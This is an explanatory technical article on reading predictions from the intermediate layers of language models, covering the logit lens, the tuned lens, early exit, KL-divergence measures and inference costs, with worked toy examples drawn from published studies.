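# Decoding from the intermediate layers of language models: the logit lens, the tuned lens and early exit

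## What does it mean to read a prediction from the middle of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own weights, the numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126.

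A language model normally produces its prediction after the last layer, but one can also compute a prediction from the output of an earlier layer, such as layer 20. Researchers do this to see how a prediction forms, and engineers do it hoping to skip the remaining layers.

### One token's path through the layers

Jurafsky and Martin use the example text "Thanks for all the", which they continue with "fish". A program first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. That number selects a row of the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector of d numbers for every vocabulary item. The width d is 1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. Some models add a second vector for the token's position, while others introduce position later, inside the layers. At this stage the vector for "the" contains no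 information about the three words before it.

Each layer changes the vector by adding to it. Inside a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both work from a normalised copy of the vector and add their result to the original. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Its value at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Write h₀ for the embedding, hₖ for the hidden state after layer k, and Fₖ for the update that layer k adds. Then, in a model with n layers,

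hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ, and therefore hₙ = h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ.

Each update in the sum depends on the previous layer's hidden states, at this position and (through attention) at earlier ones, so the layers have to run in order.

After the last layer, the model normalises hₙ. In the standard version, it subtracts the mean of hₙ's d numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a trained scale and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with d rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For a vocabulary of two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Greedy decoding always outputs the token with the highest logit, called the top-ranked token, while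 sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

### Why there is anything to read in the middle

Every layer takes in and outputs d numbers, as the additions require. The hidden state after layer 20 of 32 therefore has the same size as the last one, so the unembedding can be applied to it. Anyone with access to the weights can normalise this hidden state, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and apply softmax to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This procedure is called the logit lens. It keeps the first 20 updates in the sum above and leaves out the other 12.

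The unembedding can be applied to a vector from a middle layer because their dimensions match, but this does not guarantee a meaningful result. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the post that introduced the logit lens, describes an imaginary model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector in some arbitrary way. The rotations lose no information, but applying the unembedding to the middle states would produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why real transformers do not behave like this. Their layers add to the vector rather than replace it, so a direction that means something at one layer tends to keep its meaning at the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect readable middle layers, but they do not prove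 that any particular model has them.

The sequence of readings need not start with the input token, even though the unembedding seems to undo the embedding. There can be a crude prediction in the stream before any layer has run. Elhage and colleagues show why, using a transformer with no layers. Such a model can look only at the current token, so the best it can do is learn embedding and unembedding matrices that together reproduce how often each token follows each other token. After "Barack" it should favour "Obama", not "Barack" again. In deeper models, the same direct path remains as one contribution among many.

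The content of GPT-2's middle layers is often less crude. On the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", nostalgebraist found that the top-ranked continuation was at first "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", a real biological term. In later layers it was the correct "oregressive". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats each layer as an incremental update to a "latent prediction" of the next token, and a recent book, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), presents much the same picture as a basic intuition of the field. This picture is still an interpretation, because the sum would hold equally well in a model whose first 31 layers prepared material that only the last layer turned into a prediction.

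### Inspecting a model and stopping it early

A researcher who inspects a model runs it through all its layers and also decodes the intermediate states. The decoding takes some extra computation but does not change the model's output, and the researcher can compare each intermediate prediction with the full-depth output, which is the prediction after the last layer.

Early exit removes that safety. The system emits the token it read at layer 20 and does not run layers 21 to 32 in the normal way. A bad reading then enters the text and becomes part of the input for every later token. The system cannot check its reading against the full-depth output without losing the computation it saved. The literature does not always distinguish the two activities. Belrose and colleagues, for example, describe their method as "early exiting", although they run every layer of the models they study.

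The same reading can be useful to a researcher and useless for early exit. "Oreceptor" shows that by that depth GPT-2 is already predicting the rest of a technical word beginning with "aut". But an early exit at that layer would have output "autoreceptor", the wrong word for a paper about language models.

### How close is close enough?

The simplest way to compare an early prediction with the full-depth one is to check whether they have the same top-ranked token. At a single step of greedy decoding, only that token affects the output. Two other measures also use the probabilities.

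Perplexity measures how well predictions match real text. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then exponentiating the average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four candidates. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

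Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions with each other and needs no correct answer. For a full-depth distribution p and an early distribution q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log₂(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over every vocabulary item v. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and the value is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the vocabulary contains just "fish" and "help". The last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1; layer 20 gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

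D(p‖q) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33 bits.

Greedy decoding would output "fish" from either layer, but sampling would produce "help" four times in ten at layer 20 and once in ten at the last layer. Two layers can also differ in their top-ranked token when their distributions are almost the same. If the last layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and layer 20 gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

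Swapping p and q in the "fish" example changes the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.45 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. nostalgebraist's original post treated it as one, describing GPT-2's state as jumping away from the input at the first layer and then moving smoothly towards the output. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist added that this picture was misleading, because KL divergence does not measure steps along a path.

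The choice of measure also limits what a study can find. Divergence from the model's final output is zero at the last layer by definition, so no earlier layer can score better, whereas an earlier layer can have lower perplexity than the last.

### What a layer costs

Whether early exit is worth its risks depends on how much time or computation it saves, which differs between the two phases of running a model. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next. Engineers call this second phase decoding, a word researchers also use for turning a hidden state into a prediction.

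Attention connects the phases. At every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and the strength of each match determines how much of the corresponding value it mixes in. No token attends to later ones, so the keys and values of past tokens never change, and the system can store them in a KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that when generating n tokens, the cache reduces feedforward work from O(n²) to O(n) and attention work from O(n³) to O(n²).

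This takes memory, because every layer needs its own keys and values. In Llama 2-13B, an older Meta model with 40 layers, they take up about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The model's weights take up 26 gigabytes.

A chip has to fetch weights from memory before it can multiply by them. During prefill, one fetch serves all the tokens of the prompt, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. When the model generates for a single user, the chip has to fetch every weight again for each token, and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) therefore describes prefill as often compute bound and decoding as memory bound.

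According to the textbook, Google's TPU v5e chip can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With two-byte weights, about 240 tokens would have to share each read of the weights before arithmetic became the bottleneck. For Llama 2-13B on eight such chips, with one text of 8,192 tokens, the textbook's lower bound is 4.98 milliseconds per generated token, nearly all of it spent reading the weights and the cache. Multiplying by the weights takes about 26 billion operations, which the same chips could finish in roughly 0.02 milliseconds.

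Serving 16 users together lets their texts share each fetch of the weights, which raises total output from about 200 to 788 tokens per second. But each text has its own cache, and beyond 16 texts of this length the eight chips run out of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, finds that attention during generation stays limited by memory bandwidth whatever the batch size. Long answers also increase cache reading, since every new token has to read the keys and values of all the tokens before it. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, total cache reading grows with the square of the answer's length, plus a term for the prompt.

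Newer chips have not closed the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of NVIDIA's processors at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. When a model runs across many chips, the fixed delay of each exchange between them is another critical bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*.

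### Stopping at layer 20 of 32

Skipping a layer avoids its arithmetic and can also avoid reading its weights and its part of the cache, which accounts for most of the running time. If every token stopped after layer 20 of 32, the model would skip 37.5% of its layers, and generation could run at most 1.6 times as fast. Reading a prediction also takes time. In Llama 2-13B the unembedding contains about 164 million weights, roughly half as many as a whole layer, so reading a prediction after every layer would cancel much of the time saved by stopping early.

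If the top prediction at layer 20 of 32 would stay the same through the remaining layers, stopping there saves the computation of 12 layers and, with greedy decoding, produces the same token. But the system can't be sure the prediction would stay the same without running those layers, so it has to guess. Even when it guesses correctly, layers 21 to 32 compute no keys and values at that position for later tokens to attend to.

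## How does the logit lens work, and where does it fail?

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. In a model with n layers, the full-depth logits are

logits = norm(hₙ) U = norm(hₖ + Fₖ₊₁ + … + Fₙ) U,

where norm is the model's final normalisation, U is the unembedding and k is any layer. Replacing every update after layer k with zero gives the logit lens at that layer:

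lensₖ = norm(hₖ) U.

Softmax turns the result into probabilities. The method requires no training. However, the model's training doesn't make zero the right value for the missing updates, and Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero somewhat arbitrary.

### A model with three words

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, three layers and hidden states of two numbers. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "London" and (0, 2) for "the". The example leaves out normalisation, which would turn any state of two unequal numbers into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A token's logit is then the product of its vector with the hidden state. After "The capital of France is", the readings might be:

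| After layer | Hidden state | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities: Paris, London, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.61 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.8) | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |
| 3 | (2.0, 0.4) | 4.0, 2.4, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 |

The top-ranked token changes from "the" to "Paris" at layer 2, and layer 3 raises the probability of "Paris". The logit of "London" rises at every layer, but its probability falls at the end because the logit of "Paris" rises faster. At layer 1, the lens leaves out the updates from layers 2 and 3, which sum to (1.8, −0.6).

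Small changes to this model can make the lens fail without changing the output. Suppose layer 1 stored its two numbers in the opposite order, as (1.0, 0.2), and layer 2 swapped them back. The lens at layer 1 would then give "Paris" a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.12. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, says the method's critical limitation is its assumption that the hidden state is already in the format the output layer expects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise attributes the lens's uninterpretable readings at early layers to the assumption that all layers use the same coordinates.

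Or suppose layer 3 added (1.0, −0.4) on every text. That update would contain no information about France, and the model would have finished the computation that depends on the text by layer 2. The lens at layer 2 would still leave the update out, so it would give "Paris" too low a score on every text. Belrose and colleagues suspect that real networks do something similar, using the average of the later updates as a fixed correction.

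### What the lens showed in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The readings tended to go from nonsense in some very early layers to shallow guesses of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though not every position went through all of these phases. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". The readings converged on GPT-2's own output, which is not always the correct word. After "model with 175", for example, some layers ranked "million" first and the last layer ranked a comma first, but the abstract has "billion".

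The top-ranked token reveals only a small part of a distribution over 50,257 tokens, so nostalgebraist also tracked how the model's final top prediction ranked at each layer. By the middle layers, that token was usually near the top, even when another token still ranked first.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the logit lens before the first layer returns the input token. After the first layer, the input token disappeared from the readings almost immediately. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift across the layers from resembling the input to resembling the output. A later addendum qualified this result, reporting that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for such a large vocabulary. How its rank changed across layers depended on context, and three commas in the same passage had very different trajectories.

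The logit lens can miss information that the model later uses. In one test, GPT-2 read a text saying that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by "Other times, when people say". It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word's rank in the lens output stayed low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" in order to copy it, but for most of the network's depth the lens did not reveal that record at the position where the model had to predict the word. When a text repeated itself over and over, the lens showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network, so an early exit in the lower half would have missed a continuation obvious to a human reader.

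### Why it works at all, and what remains unexplained

The post attributes the readability of the middle layers to additive updates and weight decay. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, a single change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, this account predicts gradual change everywhere, including at the start, so it does not explain why the input disappears so abruptly. Nostalgebraist considers whether the model might keep "plasma" in another form, as the kind of word that tends to follow "plasma", but raises two objections. First, GPT-2's layers do not share weights, so each would have to learn the conversion separately. Second, the earliest readings should then look like naive guesses made without context, but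 just as often they are oddities such as "Garland".

A reader of the post proposed a simpler explanation, that the embedding amounts to a prediction from one word and the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context. Another possible reason is that when a model uses one matrix for both input and output, training shapes that matrix more for prediction than for reading. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared a version of OLMo-1B that has a shared matrix with one that has separate input and output matrices. They fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices and measured how closely the vectors for the same token then lined up, with 1 being a perfect match. The shared matrix scored 0.72 against the separate output matrix and 0.53 against the separate input matrix. Early in training, the corrections to the shared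 matrix from the output end of the network are much stronger than those from the input end.

If the same holds for GPT-2, the input vector for "plasma" mainly predicts "plasma" as the next word. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so cancelling that vector in the first layers would help the network's predictions. Lopardo and colleagues did not test this explanation of the vanishing input.

The input token also doesn't vanish from the readings as generally as the 2020 post suggested. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the readings of GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers, on the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". After the first layer, the input token was ranked first at five of the eight positions. At "architecture", it stayed first through layer 10. This is only one short phrase, but it shows that "almost never" doesn't describe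 the whole GPT-2 family.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens works less well on some models than on GPT-2. It breaks down almost completely on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open-source replication of GPT-3 that is similar in design to GPT-2. Chen and colleagues ran the same phrase through this model's 32 layers. From layer 1 to layer 20, the top-ranked token was "Supporters" at all eight positions, so a system that used the raw unembedding to exit at layer 20 would have produced only that word. Later readings included "Nonetheless", "Introduced" and "foreseen". Even after layer 31, the reading matched the full-depth output at only three of the eight positions.

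Belrose and colleagues found a different failure in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of these models' layers, the logit lens often ranked the input token highest instead of a plausible continuation. This reading contains information about the word the model has just received, but a researcher could mistake it for a prediction that the word will be repeated. Because the lens can show a guess at the next token in one model and the input token in another, or at another layer of the same model, a readable word is not enough to show what kind of information it represents.

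In 2021 nostalgebraist tried a repair for GPT-Neo, which was to keep the last layer. The modified lens feeds the intermediate state straight into layer n, adds that layer's update, and only then normalises and unembeds:

extended lensₖ = norm(hₖ + Fₙ(hₖ)) U.

If the last layer does much of the conversion into the output format, running it on earlier states should make them readable. For GPT-Neo this was only partly true. Even with this extended lens, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter model on an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The extended lens also makes the readings harder to interpret, because it gives the last layer a state from much earlier in the model, while in training that layer received only the output of the layer before it. A sensible word might then come as much from the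 last layer as from the state under study. For early exit, the extended lens requires running one more layer at every reading.

### A bias of four to five bits

The logit lens's predictions can look sensible and still be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by comparing q̄(v), the average probability that the lens at a given layer gives to token v over all positions in a large body of text, with p̄(v), the same average at the last layer. The lens is unbiased if q̄(v) = p̄(v) for every token in the vocabulary. The size of the bias is the KL divergence between the two averages, D(p̄‖q̄).

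This bias differs from the divergence at a single position. Suppose the vocabulary is "fish" and "help", and the last layer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at half the positions and 0.1 and 0.9 at the other half. A lens that gives 0.5 and 0.5 everywhere is off by 0.53 bits at every position, yet its bias is zero, because both averages are 0.5. Unbiased readings can therefore be quite uninformative. But a lens with a large bias must also be far off on average, because the divergence between the averages is never larger than the average of the divergences at single positions.

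For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer in this measurement. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens gave tokens about 16 to 32 times less probability than the model did, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token.

For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, was only 0.0068 bits, or a factor of about 1.005, even though the larger model has about 75 times as many parameters and predicts text much better. How often each token occurs is among the easiest things for a language model to learn, and even a small model gets it almost exactly right. An error of 4 bits is therefore more likely to come from the decoding than from something the layer has not yet computed.

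Conclusions about what early layers predict can depend entirely on the choice of lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and averaged the probability of each token at each layer. In early layers the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability, but the gap closed towards the end of the network. Most of its top-ranked tokens in those early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent in the corpus. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand, so a reading that is close to noise will usually pick one of them. The tuned lens, which corrects each layer's state before unembedding it, showed the opposite pattern in the same model, with more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer among the ten most frequent.

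### Why the readings are not a changing belief

nostalgebraist described the sequence of predictions as what GPT "believes" after each step. On this reading, a model whose prediction changes from "the" to "Paris" has updated its belief in light of more evidence. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational belief cannot move in a direction that is known in advance. For example, someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise an estimate from 1% to 5% on average should already hold the estimate at 5% today.

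Suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 0.01, while the last layer gives it 0.05, which is also how often the word occurs. If a bookmaker used the layer 10 probabilities to price tickets that pay a dollar when the next token is "the", a ticket would cost one cent on average. A customer who bought one at every position would collect an average of five cents per ticket without looking at the text. The same strategy would make money against any biased lens, once the customer knew which tokens it underrates.

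The argument counts against treating the readings as beliefs, but it doesn't show that the layers hold bad information. In the three-word model, a last layer that always added the same vector would produce this predictable movement, even though the hidden state at layer 2 already contained all the model's information about the text. An unbiased lens wouldn't prove that its readings were beliefs either, since a lens that returned the average word frequencies at every position would also pass the test.

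The bias affects early exit more directly, because the emitted token comes from the lens's reading. A lens that gives too little probability to common words would leave too many of them out of the generated text. Any exit rule based on the lens's probabilities would also use distorted values.

### The lens as the first term of an expansion

Chen and colleagues give the logit lens a place in a more general mathematical scheme. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance from that point, plus further terms for curvature. A jet of order m is the expansion cut off after the m-th term. Write Dec for the final step of the model, so that Dec(h) = norm(h) U. Expanding it around the state at layer k and evaluating the result at the last state gives

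Dec(hₙ) ≈ Dec(hₖ) + Dec′(hₖ)(hₙ − hₖ) + …

The logit lens keeps only the first term of the expansion, the jet of order zero. This is equivalent to setting hₙ − hₖ, the sum of all later updates, to zero. Chen and colleagues use the term "remainder" for whatever the retained terms leave out. They describe the method as a way to rewrite a computation for inspection and do not guarantee that the remainder is small, so the updates that the logit lens omits may matter to the prediction.

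The scheme also leads to an improved lens that keeps the next term, the first-order one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, this lens's reading after layer 1 matches the full-depth output at five of the eight positions in the test phrase, whereas the plain lens gives "Supporters" at all eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher-order terms may capture the indirect effects of early layers on the output.

The improved reading may be better simply because its first-order term contains the last hidden state, hₙ. In the three-word model, which has no normalisation, the first-order reading at layer 1 is (0.4, 1.2, 2.0) + (3.6, 1.2, −1.2) = (4.0, 2.4, 0.8). These are exactly the final logits, and they would be the same whatever layer 1 had computed. In a real model, only the normalisation prevents the reading from matching the final logits exactly. The GPT-Neo readings fit this explanation because, apart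 from the first position, they are nearly identical from layer 1 to layer 30. Good first-order readings are therefore weak evidence that an early layer already held the prediction, and they cannot be used for early exit, because computing them requires a full run of the model.

Chen and colleagues judge their expansions mainly by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of logits point in the same direction. First-order readings scored higher than the plain logit lens on average over 100 sentences. However, two lists of logits can score high on this measure and still give different predictions. In another variant, Chen and colleagues expanded around each layer's separate update and combined the results with fitted weights. On the test phrase, the similarity to GPT-2's own logits rounded to 1.000, but the top-ranked tokens agreed at only one of eight positions.

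## How does the tuned lens improve on the logit lens?

The logit lens sets every update after layer k to zero. The tuned lens instead estimates those updates by passing the hidden state through a small trained map before the final normalisation and unembedding. Each layer has its own map. Training the maps requires running the full model, but decoding at layer 20 afterwards requires only that layer's hidden state, so the tuned lens can be used for early exit.

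### A constant, then a matrix

Belrose and colleagues build the map in two steps. The first step adds a constant vector bₖ in place of the missing updates:

debiased lensₖ = norm(hₖ + bₖ) U.

In the three-word model, suppose again that layer 3 adds (1.0, −0.4) on every text. After layer 2, the hidden state is (1.0, 0.8), and the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40. The tuned lens first adds b₂ = (1.0, −0.4), which changes the state to (2.0, 0.4). This is the model's last hidden state, so the tuned lens gives "Paris" the model's final probability of 0.80.

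A constant cannot repair a change of coordinates. Take the variant in which layer 1 stores its two numbers in reverse order. On one text, layer 1 stores (1.0, 0.2) where the unembedding expects (0.2, 1.0), so the lens would have to add (−0.8, 0.8). On another text it stores (0.2, 1.0) where the unembedding expects (1.0, 0.2), and the lens would have to add (0.8, −0.8). No single vector does both, but one matrix does:

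(1.0, 0.2) × [0 1; 1 0] = (1.0×0 + 0.2×1, 1.0×1 + 0.2×0) = (0.2, 1.0).

This swap matrix, written here row by row, exchanges the two numbers of any state. On the first text it brings the probability of "Paris" at layer 1 from 0.61 back to 0.12, the value before the reversal. The second step therefore adds a trained matrix Aₖ with d rows and d columns, which gives the full tuned lens:

tuned lensₖ = norm(hₖAₖ + bₖ) U.

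The matrix and the bias vector together form the translator for layer k. According to the documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software package, translators are needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The matrix can undo rotation and stretching, and the bias can undo a shift.

A translator can also reproduce part of what the later layers compute. In the swapped model, training would continue after restoring the reading of "Paris" to 0.12, because the target is the full-depth value of 0.80. If the updates of layers 2 and 3 summed to (1.8, −0.6) on average, the bias would include that sum, and the tuned lens would already read "Paris" at layer 1. Similarly, the matrix can absorb any part of the later updates that is a linear function of the hidden state. A tuned reading of "Paris" at layer 1 therefore shows that an affine map (a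 matrix plus a constant) can predict "Paris" from that state, but not that the model has already computed that answer. A translator cannot reproduce attention in the later layers, because it receives the hidden state at only one position.

### Outlier dimensions and drifting covariance

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and a few of these often vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues call them rogue dimensions, a term from earlier work. They affect the logit lens because the final normalisation divides the whole state by its standard deviation. In a state of 100 numbers that average zero and have a typical size of 1, changing one number to 100 raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 10. Normalisation then makes the other 99 roughly ten times smaller, and their contributions to the logits shrink too. When a rogue dimension is present in the middle of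 a model but absent at the end, or the reverse, the logit lens puts the other numbers on the wrong scale.

Belrose and colleagues looked for these effects in the largest model of Pythia, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers in the hidden state varies together across texts, and then measured how similar the matrices of different layers were. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result. With those two removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The last layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every hidden state as if it came from the last layer.

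### Training a translator

Training leaves the model's own weights fixed and adjusts only Aₖ and bₖ. Its objective is to make the average of

D(full-depth distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution at layer k)

as small as possible. For the logit lens at layer 1 of the original three-word model, this divergence is about 1.9 bits. Training changes the translator in whatever direction lowers the average of such values over many positions.

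Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's output rather than to predict the token that actually comes next in the text, because a lens trained on the actual tokens might learn things the model has not learned. Suppose a hidden state contains a clue to the next word that the later layers never use. A lens trained on the actual tokens would learn to use the clue and could predict the text better than the model does. Its predictions would then partly reflect what the lens had learned rather than what the model had. Under the KL objective, using the clue raises the loss whenever it moves the lens's prediction away from the model's output. If the model is about to answer "London" wrongly, the lens minimizes its loss by predicting "London" too.

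Each translator starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total. The learning rate falls steadily to zero, and a mild penalty discourages large weights. Where possible, the training text comes from the validation set of the model's original training data, with a separate part of that set kept for evaluation. A complete set of translators takes less than an hour to train on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

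The tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding, so each layer's translator is much smaller than a new unembedding would be. In the largest GPT-2, with d = 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257, a translator matrix has 2.56 million weights, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million. Over 48 layers, the translator matrices have 123 million weights in total, while new unembeddings would have 3.9 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself. Belrose and colleagues also report that a separately trained unembedding needs many more steps and larger batches, and often ends with worse perplexity. Some later work uses the name "tuned lens" for a design with separately trained unembeddings. *L³* (2026), a paper on a new type of model layer, describes training a new normalisation and unembedding for each layer with 500 passes over about 4.2 million tokens, which is 32 times as many tokens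 processed as in the original recipe.

For early exit, the translator adds little computation to each reading. In Llama 2-13B, where d is 5,120, it would have about 26 million weights, on top of the 164 million in the unembedding that every reading already uses.

### Perplexity, bias and transfer

On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has the same design, the tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions well before layer 21, where the extended logit lens first produced any. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the translator only does what the extended lens's extra layer does. They compared the two lenses on the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, with and without the model's last layer. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity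 in both cases, so the translator corrects something that the last layer alone does not.

The tuned lens also had a much smaller bias towards particular tokens than the logit lens, whose bias was 4 to 5 bits. The training objective makes this likely. If a hidden state contained nothing useful about the text, the tuned lens could do no better than give every token its average probability in the full model's output, which would leave it with no bias. This also accounts for Gupta and colleagues' finding that, at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, most of the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common. They attribute the pattern to the model guessing from word frequency before it has processed much context. The same pattern would appear if the guess came from the translator, which is trained to predict as accurately as possible even when the hidden state contains little information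 about the next word.

A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers as well. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each Pythia 12B translator to every other layer and recording how much its prediction loss rose, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was low between nearby layers. It also tended to be lower between layers with more similar covariance, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean that ranking layer pairs by penalty exactly reverses their ranking by similarity. This supports the view that correcting drift is a large part of what translators do. Translators trained on layers after the two outlier dimensions appear did worse on earlier layers than translators trained on layers before them did on later ones.

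Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 13B on conversations. Belrose and colleagues combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. On RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the lens trained on Vicuna. The two lenses did not differ significantly on a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. Fine-tuning had evidently changed Vicuna's internal coordinates very little, at least in this one pair of models. Someone who fine-tunes a model this way may be able to keep using its old lens.

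### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A lens can have low perplexity even if it relies on different information from its model. The model might predict "Paris" using one feature of the hidden state, while the translator uses another that happens to occur in the same texts. Training the translator on the model's own output does not rule this out. Belrose and colleagues therefore changed hidden states and compared the effects on the lens and on the model.

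Their first test, causal basis extraction, searches for the directions in the hidden state that the lens depends on most. A direction here is a vector of length 1, and the state's component along it is a single number. The test erases a direction by replacing that number with its average over many texts. The influence of direction v on the lens is then

σ(v) = average of D(lens output before erasing v ‖ lens output after erasing v).

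An optimiser finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Replacing the component along a direction with its average is safer than setting it to zero. A component that is close to 50 on every text contains almost no information about any particular text, but setting it to zero could still disrupt layers that depend on a value near 50.

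Next, the experimenters erased the same directions from the model's hidden states at every position, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the ranking of directions by their influence on the lens closely matched the ranking by their influence on the model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. A lens that relied on features the model doesn't use would have produced such directions, so this is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on them at that layer. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

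The first test compares only the sizes of effects, so it would count a match if erasing a feature raised "dog" in the lens and "cat" in the model by the same amount. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, compares the directions of the effects. It takes the lens's ten most influential directions at a layer and, at one token, replaces the part of the hidden state along them with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text. The resulting change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final output is the response.

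The test compares the two using changes in the logarithms of the probabilities, with more weight on tokens that are likely under the model. The result is a similarity between −1 and 1. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "fish" and "help", and an edit raises the probability of "fish" from 0.6 to 0.8 in the lens and from 0.9 to 0.95 in the model. The similarity is 1 because "fish" becomes more likely in both, even though the changes differ in size. If "fish" had become less likely in the model, the similarity would be −1. With a real vocabulary, most values fall in between.

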